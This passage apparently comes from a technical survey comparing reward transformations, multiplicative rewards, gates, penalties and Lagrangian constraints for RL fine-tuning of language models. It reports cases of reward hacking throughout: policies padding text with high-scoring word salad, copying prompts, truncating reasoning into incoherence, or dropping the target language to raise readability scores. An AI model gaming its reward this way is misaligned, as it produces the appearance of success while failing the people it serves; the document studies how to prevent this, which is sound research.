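The main comparison used Gemma 2 2B, trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each model's answers against those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The win rates are adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench is a separate test that scores conversation out of 10. In the formulas, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards so far.

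| Reward used in training | Formula | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Untransformed | r | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised | (r − μ) / s | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of references) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max | (r − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
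| Sigmoid | σ(r − r of the reference) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1 per cent means that training on the untransformed reward had ruined the model. One answer, to a request for slides on microchips in aerospace, included the instruction to "fuse captivating cosmic threads" and more phrases like it. Fu and colleagues describe this as stuffing incoherent text with words that the reward model scores highly. Other answers were very long, or covered the right topic without answering the question.

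Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward at any given moment, probably because its limits move. As the policy finds answers with higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing its reward. A fixed cap worked much better. In a separate test, limiting the reward to 5.0 greatly reduced reward hacking.

Min-max scaling is the most informative result on the question of shape, because it came within four percentage points of the sigmoid even though it is linear at any given point in training. It changes the size of the reward. As the range of scores grows, the line becomes flatter and the KL penalty counts for more by comparison. Dividing a reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient by ten.

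The untransformed reward might also have done better with a stronger KL penalty. The comparison used a coefficient of 0.005 for every method. In the test of ceilings, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the untransformed reward's win rate, so some of the gap between win rates of 0.1 and 70.8 per cent is probably due to the strength of the reward rather than its curve. The curve seems to have mattered more in longer training. After a second pass through the data, min-max scaling's win rate had fallen somewhat, while the sigmoid's had held steady.

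The log-sigmoid's 47.6 per cent is harder to reconcile with its earlier success. It kept the model from collapsing, and the trained model scored higher on MT-Bench than the starting model, but it did not stop the reward hacking. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, which may have caused problems for the critic. The test also used a single overall score, so it did not measure the log-sigmoid's advantage in combining several scores.

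Designers sometimes cap one term of a summed reward instead of the total. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) rewards length only up to 150 words, to encourage developed answers without encouraging padding. Setting such a cap requires deciding how much is enough, which is easier for word counts than for coherence scores.

### Limits of the sigmoid result

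Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly raises the quality of the best model saved during training. With the untransformed reward, a model improves and then deteriorates, and a developer who stops at the right moment gets nearly the same quality. The sigmoid gives the developer a longer period in which to stop and makes that period easier to recognise, because the reward levels off at about the right time.

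The benefit also depended on the algorithm and the model. The researchers repeated the comparison between the sigmoid and the untransformed reward on other base models, using dialogue data and a different judge. With PPO, the untransformed reward led to reward hacking on Gemma 2 2B and collapse on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the sigmoid prevented both.

With GRPO, which has no critic, the differences were smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with the untransformed reward fell from about 68 to 52 per cent late in training, while the win rate with the sigmoid reward ended near 62 per cent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward caused lasting problems, and the untransformed reward finished slightly ahead, at 84 per cent compared with 81 for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning makes it less sensitive to the reward's shape, but they did not test this.

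This last case is the closest to the simplification study, *Right at My Level*, which used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a related model of the same size. It suggests that a saturating curve may not help in such a set-up, but the evidence is inconclusive because the sigmoid was applied to the only reward. Under GRPO, applying an increasing curve to a single reward changes the spacing of the rollouts in a group but not their order. Re-RIGHT's quadratic applies to one of three reward terms, so it can also change the order.

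Two of the researchers also checked the automated judge for this second set of experiments by comparing 200 pairs of answers by hand. They preferred the sigmoid-trained policy in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of cases, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent, and agreed with each other on 78 per cent of the pairs.

### The curves side by side

The table includes Re-RIGHT's quadratic and the two linear versions that may have preceded it. "Low" and "high" refer to the score before transformation.

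| Curve | Slope at low scores | Slope at high scores | Bounded above | Bounded below | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Constant | Constant | Only if the score is | Only if the score is | Used as the baseline |
| Linear with a floor | Zero below the floor, then constant | Constant | Yes, for coherence | Yes | Nothing published |
| Quadratic with a floor | Zero below the floor, steepest just above it | Falls to zero | Yes | Yes | Naturalness, with no linear run to compare |
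| Log-sigmoid | Close to 1 | Close to zero | Yes | No | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Inada | 2 | Falls towards zero | No | No | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Sigmoid | Close to zero | Close to zero | Yes | Yes | General preference |
| Clipping to a moving range | Zero outside the range | Zero outside the range | Only at a given moment | Only at a given moment | General preference |
| Min-max | Constant, but smaller as the range grows | The same | Yes | Yes | General preference |
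| Fixed ceiling | Constant | Zero above the ceiling | Yes | Only if the score is | General preference |

Only the quadratic shape was tested with a separate naturalness score. The other experiments give indirect evidence about naturalness. Their untransformed rewards sometimes produced word salad, stock phrases or irrelevant disclaimers, and some of the transformations reduced these faults. In those cases the policy was overoptimising a preference score in which fluency was one of many factors. With the linear penalty in Re-RIGHT, the text may instead have become unnatural because the policy was using easier vocabulary.

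Re-RIGHT's coherence score also moves in the opposite direction from the one Fu and colleagues assume in their second principle. They assume a score that starts in the middle and rises, so that flattening takes effect late in training. Re-RIGHT's score starts at 88.7 and falls, so its policy begins on the flatter part of the quadratic and moves to the steeper part as its text gets worse.

### Very bad text on each curve

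The volcano sentences show why the lower end of a curve matters when rewards are added together. The table shows three of the curves applied to the sentences' invented coherence scores (c), plus twice the vocabulary coverage, as before. Each curve has its reference or threshold at 0.8. The sigmoid is σ(10 × (c − 0.8)). The log-sigmoid is 0.2 × log σ(10 × (c − 0.8)), which has a slope of about 2 for bad text, like the Inada curve. These settings are only for illustration.

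| Rewrite | Coherence score | Log-sigmoid | Inada | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volcano erupted and left the town under ash. | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.62 |
| The volcano opened and left the town under ash. | 0.85 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under ash. | 0.65 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under old fire. | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

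With the sigmoid, the nonsense about old fire gets the highest reward. The coherence term can deduct at most 1, and the sentence loses nearly that much, but its perfect coverage still counts in full. The quadratic with a floor has the same weakness. The log-sigmoid and the Inada curve keep deducting as the score falls, so the nonsense's reward is below the group's average and GRPO would make it less probable.

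Neither curve ranks "The volcano opened" first at the weights shown. Raising the weight of the Inada term by a fifth puts it first and leaves the nonsense last. The sigmoid also ranks it first at a weight of 1.5, but the nonsense still scores above "The mountain opened". A limit on the deduction is harmless only if gains in the other terms can't exceed the limit.

If the deduction is unlimited, one disastrous rollout can widen the spread of rewards so much that the differences among the other seven have little effect on that update. A designer might prefer a straight line that continues below the floor, or a floor low enough that the policy rarely reaches it.

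The logarithmic part of the Inada curve has almost no effect in this example. On a coherence score between 0 and 1 with a threshold of 0.8, its slope falls only from 1 at the threshold to 0.83 at a perfect score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the curve to preference scores, which can range over several points. A curve from such an experiment needs rescaling to have the same effect on a judge's rating.

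### Flattening the other term

The experiments on preference scores suggest capping the reward for vocabulary coverage, a change that Re-RIGHT does not discuss. Fixed ceilings and sigmoids limit the score that the policy over-optimizes, which in Re-RIGHT is coverage rather than coherence. If coverage above 0.8 earned no extra reward, the nonsense sentence would fall from 2.20 to 1.80, below the group's average, even with the raw coherence score left unchanged.

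That ceiling would have little effect where the text is worst. The published policy averages 57.7 per cent coverage for English A1, so few of its rollouts are likely to reach 80 per cent. A curve that flattens gradually, such as a logarithm of coverage, would also affect those texts, but it would be steepest where coverage is lowest. At beginner levels, where sources start at about 20 per cent, it could therefore encourage the first crude replacements even more strongly than the linear term does.

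## Products, gates, fixed penalties and constraints

The curves discussed so far all change one term of a sum. In a sum, a large gain in one score can offset any limited loss in another, which is why the nonsense about old fire kept a high reward under both the quadratic and the sigmoid. Designers can also multiply the scores, withhold the reward from texts that fail a test, deduct a fixed amount for particular faults, or set a minimum level of naturalness and let the training program find the weight that achieves it.

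### Multiplying the scores

The simplest product of vocabulary coverage, v, and the coherence score, c, is

total reward = v × c

The value of improving either score then depends on the other. The partial derivatives, which give the slope of the reward as one score changes and the other stays fixed, are

∂(v × c) / ∂v = c and ∂(v × c) / ∂c = v

The weighted sum 2v + c always has a slope of 2 in v and 1 in c. The table applies both rewards to the invented volcano sentences.

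| Rewrite | Coverage | Coherence score | Weighted sum | Product | Advantage with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volcano erupted and left the town under ash. | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.38 | −0.17 |
| The volcano opened and left the town under ash. | 0.6 | 0.85 | 2.05 | 0.51 | +0.83 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under ash. | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.25 | 0.52 | +0.91 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under old fire. | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.20 | −1.57 |

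The nonsense about old fire scores higher than "The volcano opened" in the sum, at 2.20 to 2.05. In the product it scores lower, at 0.20 to 0.51, because its coherence score of 0.2 reduces the reward for perfect coverage by four-fifths. The product also varies how much extra coverage is needed to offset each lost point of coherence, which is about 0.7 points for "The volcano opened" and 5 points for a text like the nonsense sentence.

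"The mountain opened" still comes first, by 0.01. Doubling the coherence score doesn't make coherence count for more, because it doubles every reward in the group and GRPO cancels the change. Raising the score to a power does give it more weight. With v × c², "The volcano opened" comes first at 0.43 and the nonsense falls to 0.04.

Unlike a sum under GRPO, a product depends on where each score has its zero. If Re-RIGHT had multiplied its three scores, subtracting the source's coverage would have reduced the reward for a word-for-word copy to zero, but it would also have made small gains in coverage raise the reward sharply. Using the average scores from the ablation, the product without the subtraction is 0.51 for the full-reward policy, 0.38 for the policy trained without the coherence term and 0.50 for a perfect copy. With the subtraction, the two policies earn 0.177 and 0.169, so the full-reward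 policy's more natural text has almost no lead. If a rollout has lower coverage than its source, the coverage factor is negative, so worse writing earns a higher reward.

The main drawback of multiplying scores is that a low score weakens the incentive to improve the others. If every rollout for a prompt has a coherence score of zero, every product is zero, and the policy learns nothing about vocabulary either. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing disordered speech, notes that multiplying its coverage score by its phonetic-match score would have this problem. It instead adds the logarithm of the coverage score to the phonetic-match score, so the incentive to improve coverage remains when the phonetic match is poor.

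### An early product in text simplification

Zhang and Lapata added their scores, so a sentence with no fluency could still earn the rewards for simplicity and meaning. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) instead multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and salience (how much of the source's content survives) to train GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs. They reasoned that a product responds to a sharp fall in any one score.

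The fluency factor has two parts. One compares the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the words of the source with the average for the rewrite:

fluency score = 1 − (average for the source − average for the rewrite) / 1.3, limited to between 0 and 1

This function is linear between a minimum and a maximum. A rewrite at least as predictable as its source gets the maximum score, so the policy gains nothing by making its text even blander. A rewrite whose words are typically about a quarter as probable gets zero. The researchers chose 1.3 because simplifications by human editors then scored 0.9 on average. The other part is a classifier that they retrained throughout to distinguish real paragraphs from the policy's current output.

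They also multiplied the reward by two pass/fail checks, so that failing either gave a total of zero. One rejects rewrites shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the length of the source. The other rejects any rewrite that names a person, place or organisation missing from the source, which catches many invented facts but also penalises a harmless change from "La Paz" to "Bolivia". Such a false alarm reduces the whole reward to zero, however good the rewrite is otherwise, whereas a penalty added to the reward would lower it only by a set amount.

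Without the fluency factor, the policy wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", but most automatic measures improved. The share of rewrites with an easier reading level on the Lexile scale rose from 72 to 95 per cent, and SARI, which compares a rewrite with human simplifications, rose from 0.709 to 0.718. The other factors in the product therefore did not prevent broken text.

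People took an average of 143 seconds to answer comprehension questions using rewrites from the policy trained with the full reward, compared with 174 seconds using the original articles. The rewrites were 13 per cent shorter. After adjusting for length, the researchers calculated a speed-up of 1.06, compared with 1.15 for simplifications by human editors. Some of the writing was still odd. In one rewrite, a statement that libraries had held 54 of 70 planned camps "virtually" became a statement that 54 "were held mostly".

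This is good evidence that a product can train a usable simplifier. It does not show that the product was better than a sum, because Laban and colleagues did not train a model on the sum of the same scores.

### Adding and multiplying length penalties

The best-documented comparison of additive and multiplicative penalties concerns the length of answers, not their naturalness. Reinforcement learning often makes models write longer answers than necessary. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares existing penalties with a new method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. The table describes the length terms listed in the paper.

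| Method | Combination | Length term | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | Added | Falls in a straight line on either side of a target length | Same as on correct ones |
| DAPO | Added | Zero at first, then a straight line down to −1 at the limit, then flat | Same as on correct ones |
| Kimi k1.5 | Added | Straight line from 0.5 for the group's shortest answer to −0.5 for its longest | Deductions only |
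| Truncation | Added | −1 above a fixed length | None |
| Efficiently | Added | Deduction that follows a sigmoid, centred on the group's average length | None |
| LC-R1 | Added | Bonus that falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum length | None |
| GR³ | Multiplied | 1 / (1 + α × length / group's average length) | None if the task reward is zero |

For mathematics, the researchers set α to 0.33. A correct answer then keeps 75 per cent of its reward if it is of average length, 60 per cent if it is twice that length, and 86 per cent if it is half that length.

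Their argument against adding is that the policy can raise the length term without doing the task. Let R be the task reward and S the length term. In the sum R + λS, an improvement in S adds the same amount to a wrong answer as to a correct one. In the product R × S, the slope with respect to S is R, so brevity earns nothing when the answer is wrong and most when it is right. They also worked this out for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The product minus its average is

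R × (S − average S) + average S × (R − average R) − covariance of R and S

The first part multiplies the effect of length by the rollout's own task reward. The corresponding part of the sum is λ × (S − average S), which does not depend on the answer's quality.

In training, the added penalty reduced the task reward at every weight the researchers tried, as the policy rapidly shortened its answers. With the multiplied penalty, the task reward kept improving. They present this result as training curves, without final scores. Under GRPO, even a tiny weight on the added penalty may do harm. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, the added penalty makes their rewards differ only by length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight, and the shortest wrong answers get a large positive advantage. The multiplied penalty gives all 16 a reward of zero, so they don't change the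 policy. A run with the Kimi k1.5 penalty collapsed, which Li and colleagues attribute to the same shortcut of shortening answers.

Several methods were also tested on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, and MATH500, which is easier. All the results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps. The numbers after "Truncation" are token limits, and those after "Efficiently" are penalty weights.

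| Training method | AIME24: score | AIME24: tokens | MATH500: score | MATH500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation, 4k | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation, 8k | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Efficiently, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Efficiently, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

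GR³ had the highest score on both tests and used 32 and 58 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO alone. But we can't use these scores to compare adding a length penalty with multiplying by one. Truncation and Efficiently penalise only correct answers, and Li and colleagues show that with pass/fail rewards such a penalty is equivalent to a product, since a wrong answer gets zero either way and a correct one gets 1 minus a deduction. The differences in the table must therefore come from the shape of the length term and other details of training. For example, GR³ discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, because GRPO would otherwise discourage the longer answers even though they are just as correct.

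Efficiently scores low on MATH500 because of the shape of its penalty, which measures length in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems, all the answers have nearly the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens can bring a heavy deduction. The policy learned to shorten its reasoning until it was incoherent. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one garbled line and answered −2i, when the correct answer is −2 + 7i. GR³ divides by the average length, which does not shrink towards zero as the answers become closer in length.

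The researchers also trained chat models on a continuous reward, the kind a naturalness judge would give. Their eight-billion-parameter model initially scored 77.2 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, and its answers averaged 1,171 tokens. GRPO alone raised the score to 90.6 but doubled the average length to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with an average length of 1,178 tokens. In this experiment α was 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average answer lowered its reward by about 0.13%.

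In the same chat setting, they tried subtracting a penalty only when the task reward exceeded a threshold. Task rewards were lower than with GRPO alone at every threshold, and answers were shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the sudden change in reward at the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, an answer scoring 0.81 ends up with 0.71, less than a worse answer that scores 0.79 and isn't penalized.

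In text simplification, the closest equivalent of a short wrong answer is a copy of the source, which also earns a high total without doing the task. The case for multiplying may therefore partly apply here. But any policy can shorten its answers, whereas making easy words read naturally takes skill, so added coherence penalties won't necessarily fail just because added length penalties did.

### Gates and fixed deductions

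A gate gives a text its normal reward only if the text passes a test. Texts that fail get a fixed reward, such as 0 or −1. Re-RIGHT's meaning term has a gate that rollouts fail if they have fewer sentences than the source.

A naturalness gate might count coverage only when the coherence score is at least 0.8. Of the volcano sentences, "The volcano opened" would then get the highest reward, 0.6, and both "mountain" sentences would get nothing. With the gate at 0.6, "The mountain opened" would get the highest reward. Above the threshold, a higher coherence score doesn't increase the reward, so the policy can give up naturalness for easier words until the score is just above the threshold. Judge errors matter most there. If scores can be off by 0.03 and the gate is at 0.8, a text that deserves 0.82 may get its full reward or none.

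The fixed reward for failure is a separate choice. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared two values for it in models that turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams. Invalid outputs earn −1 in one version and 0 in the other. An output counts as valid if software can convert it into a diagram with at least two elements. Valid outputs earn the average of their scores for following the notation's rules (syntax), being easy to read, and matching a reference diagram. The table gives results on 105 test descriptions for two models that were trained on example diagrams before reinforcement learning.

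| Model | Reward for invalid output | Syntax | Readability | Match to reference | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |

Without the −1 penalty, Qwen produced essentially the same simple diagram structure for every description. Its syntax scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002. Llama barely changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

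The researchers suggest that the penalty preserved variety in Qwen because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. This fits poorly with their data, since the single template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, more than the varied diagrams were. They also suggest that Llama was unaffected because it already produced valid output reliably after learning from examples. But at that stage only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid, compared with 78 of Qwen's.

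Qwen's template diagrams earn slightly less reward on average than its varied ones (0.75 against 0.76, counting invalid outputs as zero), so the policy seems to have got stuck using the template.

Group normalisation is another possible explanation. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compared four rollouts at a time. Suppose three valid rollouts earn 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and the fourth is invalid. The invalid rollout's advantage is about −1.73 whether it earns 0 or −1, so the larger penalty hardly discourages it any further. But the larger penalty does shrink the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid rollouts, from 0.12 to 0.05. The −1 penalty may therefore have slowed the drift towards a template by weakening the pressure for small gains in quality, though nobody has tested this.

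Other runs make a general rule about the penalty unlikely. When Rombach and colleagues skipped the training on examples, removing the penalty again lowered Qwen's syntax score, from 0.875 to 0.784, but raised Llama's from 0.664 to 0.850. Llama also collapsed with the penalty in place when syntax made up 60 per cent of the reward. Each setting had only one training run, and two settings with mathematically identical rewards gave Llama syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926, a difference of 0.057. Qwen's earlier change of 0.138 is more than twice that, so it may well be real, but its cause is unknown.

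### Several penalties at once

A reward can include several fixed deductions. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. A post earned between about 0.1 and 0.8 for resembling earlier posts that had done well. In an early run, the model's eight rollouts per article became identical after about 100 steps, each giving just the article's title and a link. The researchers added deductions for similar rollouts and repeated phrases, alongside others for copying the prompt, suspicious patterns and empty responses.

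The model then began to copy its prompt, and later its general instructions, instead of writing posts. Krishnan and Evans concluded that any original post risked several deductions at once, so familiar text was safer. They cut the deductions by 60 to 75 per cent and recommend that deductions add up to no more than half of a typical positive reward.

A large fixed deduction could plausibly push a model toward dull text. Suppose an original post gets a reward of 0.6 but loses 0.85 half the time. Its average reward is 0.175, so a dull post that reliably gets 0.3 does better. If the deduction is only 0.25, the original post averages 0.475 and does better than the dull one. The total deducted matters less than how unevenly it is spread across the rollouts in a group, because deducting the same amount from every rollout doesn't change the advantages.

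This evidence comes from one informal report on a very small model, though. The researchers also reworded the instructions that the model had been copying, and they did not test the two changes separately. Their figures conflict too. In one place they give the maximum total deduction before the cut as 0.85, but in another they give it as 2.8 before the cut and 0.85 after. A maximum of 0.85 would also break their own rule. Copying the prompt also carried a deduction of 0.2 to 0.3, so their account does not fully explain why the model settled on copying.

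### Constraints and a price that adjusts

All these methods require the designer to decide in advance how much bad writing should cost. With a constraint, the designer decides how natural the text must be, and the training program adjusts the cost. For simplification, the goal could be the highest possible coverage with an average coherence score of at least 0.85. The program turns this into an ordinary sum,

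total reward = 2 × coverage + μ × coherence score

where μ is a weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of rollouts, the program updates it:

new μ = μ + step size × (required coherence − average coherence), but never below 0

Suppose μ is 1, the step size is 2 and the policy has learned to write "The mountain opened", which scores 0.65 for coherence. The shortfall is 0.20, so μ rises by 0.4 to 1.4. If the policy doesn't change, two more updates take μ to 2.2. "The volcano opened" then earns 3.07 and "The mountain opened" earns 3.03, so the policy gains by switching. Switching brings coherence to exactly 0.85, so μ stops changing. The designer didn't have to work out beforehand that the right weight was slightly above 2.

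Two papers from October 2023 applied this approach to language models trained on human feedback. *Safe RLHF* (2023) alternates between updating the model and updating a multiplier, μ, on a cost score, and it tracks that score with a moving average. It also divides by 1 + μ to keep updates from growing as μ rises.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used constraints to stop scores from rising too far. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for word overlap with a human reply and another for matching its intent. Training on either score alone improved a separate measure of text quality and diversity up to a point, then made it worse. They used the scores at those turning points as targets. Their best version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while multipliers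 held both scores at their targets.

This version beat a weighted sum with fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights after ten trial runs. It also beat a reward that subtracted the square of each score's distance from its target, again with fixed weights. The second result is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a quadratic penalty and a constraint, although the quadratic penalty applied to overlap and intent rather than naturalness. The results are averages of five runs per method, but the researchers measured quality with automatic scores, not human ratings.

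The method depends on choosing the right targets. Targets 10 per cent too low made quality level off sooner, and targets 10 per cent too high made quality worse. Finding the turning points also required some access to the true measure of quality, which for naturalness would probably mean judgements from human readers.

Multipliers can also be slow to adjust, or unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues found that theirs could stay high for too long after the policy had met its target, and they limited the optimiser's momentum to reduce this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found the same problem. It traced the delay to the S-shaped function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1, and replaced the function with clipping.

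Sometimes the multiplier does not converge. If the required coherence in the volcano example were 0.80, none of the four sentences would match it. The policy would alternate between "The volcano opened" and "The mountain opened", and would meet the requirement only on average, by writing the better sentence three times out of four. The standard theoretical guarantees also apply only to the average of all the policies during training, not to the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update intended to make the final policy converge as well.

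*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that averaging the parameters of a large model is infeasible in practice, and replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is above the threshold. This resembles a capped penalty, but it depends on the policy's average cost rather than the cost of each text. The policy may still exceed the threshold by a small, bounded amount, and the designer again has to choose the penalty's weight.

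### Constraints on how often text fails

Like a linear term, a constraint on the average score allows some very bad text. A policy that writes gibberish a tenth of the time can still meet a required average of 0.85 if its other texts score 0.95. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how often rollouts fail. Each rollout counts as 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, and the multiplier rises while the failure rate is above the limit. If at most 5 per cent of texts were allowed to score below 0.7, the policy that writes gibberish a tenth of the time would face a rising penalty.

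The method's adaptation to GRPO normalises each score separately before combining them. If the scores are added first, they all share one standard deviation, so raising one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the other terms. Normalising separately removed this side effect and made training more stable. In a simple grid world, in simulated driving and on mathematics, the method kept to the limits better than the alternatives without losing performance. The tests did not cover naturalness.

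Limits on failure rates have the same weakness as gates, because training doesn't reward the policy for doing better than the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) studies agents that must not overspend, and derives that when training settles with a multiplier above zero and below any cap, the agent overspends at exactly the permitted rate. A simplifier with a 5 per cent limit would probably give one learner in 20 a text below the threshold, and many of the others a text barely above it.

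The same paper uses a separate multiplier for each spending budget. Re-RIGHT could likewise use one for each target level instead of a single coherence weight. The weight could then rise at A1, where the published text is least natural, without discouraging simplification at C2. The designer would still have to decide how natural text can be when limited to beginners' vocabulary. If the policy could not meet the requirement, the multiplier would keep rising until coherence outweighed everything else, and the policy would probably go back to copying the source.

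## How normalisation and the KL penalty change the effect

After the designer's curve is applied to the reward, GRPO normalises rewards within each group, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards high-reward text. Either step can strengthen the curve's effect, weaken it or almost cancel it.

### The term that varies most

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a reward term affects training only if it varies between rollouts in the same group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures each term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If the terms are uncorrelated and the group is very large, this correlation is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. A term with twice the standard deviation of another therefore has twice the correlation with the advantage.

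When the coherence scores in a group are close together, the standard deviation of the coherence reward is roughly the curve's slope times the standard deviation of the scores. The quadratic therefore gives coherence little influence where it is flat and a lot where it is steep. The table shows two invented groups with the same vocabulary coverage. Every text in group 2 has a coherence score 0.25 lower than its counterpart in group 1. The total reward is Re-RIGHT's quadratic plus twice the coverage.

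| Rollout | Coverage | Coherence, group 1 | Advantage, group 1 | Coherence, group 2 | Advantage, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.98 | −1.48 | 0.73 | +0.90 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.96 | −0.36 | 0.71 | +0.37 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.83 | 0.70 | +0.43 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.91 | +1.00 | 0.66 | −1.69 |

In group 1, the weighted coverage term has a standard deviation of 0.045 and the coherence reward only 0.018, so the text with the easiest words does best. In group 2, the standard deviation of the coherence reward rises to 0.098, and the same text does worst. With the raw coherence score as the reward, the advantages would be the same in both groups, and C and D would tie for first place. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* derives the extreme case for groups in which every attempt fails, where a term that has levelled off drops out of the advantage because its differences become negligible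 beside those of the other terms.

Correlation between the terms also affects the size of the advantages. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a total reward is the sum of the variances and covariances of its terms. Coverage usually falls as coherence rises, so their covariance is negative and the total varies less than it would if they were uncorrelated. In group 1, the total's standard deviation is 0.029, less than that of coverage alone. Dividing by this smaller number enlarges all four advantages without changing their order. A term on a large scale can also dominate the total variance. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of it.

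Ichihara and colleagues observed this kind of dominance in a task close to text simplification. They trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training curves they show for Sarashina, a Japanese model, readability consistently varied more than accuracy. GRPO raised this model's readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese characters altogether, and its English output scored 0.99 for readability.

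The researchers then normalised each reward separately before adding them. Sarashina's readability rose to 0.76 and its accuracy to 0.69. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, against 66.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO. For Llama, the judge's preference rate was 68.8 per cent with separate normalisation and 35.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO.

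Patching the reward also worked. When Llama translated into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of output in other languages from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent. A large fixed penalty for using the wrong language cut this to 1.2 per cent, and the gap between the two methods almost closed.

### Normalising each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published a similar method in January 2026. For each reward k and rollout i, it calculates

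Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean of reward k in the group) / (standard deviation of reward k in the group)

It then adds these values with the designer's weights,

Aᵢ = w₁A₁,ᵢ + w₂A₂,ᵢ + …

and normalises the sums once more across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps updates from growing as the designer adds rewards.

The GDPO paper's main argument is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a prompt has two rollouts, each scored on two pass/fail rewards, and one rollout fails both. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it passes one or both, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is larger when the gap between the rollouts' total rewards is larger. GDPO gives that rollout twice the advantage for passing both.

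The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The mathematics scores come from AIME, a set of competition problems, and the length limit was 4,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, using software tools | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, mathematics | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
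| | Answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, mathematics | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Answers over the limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

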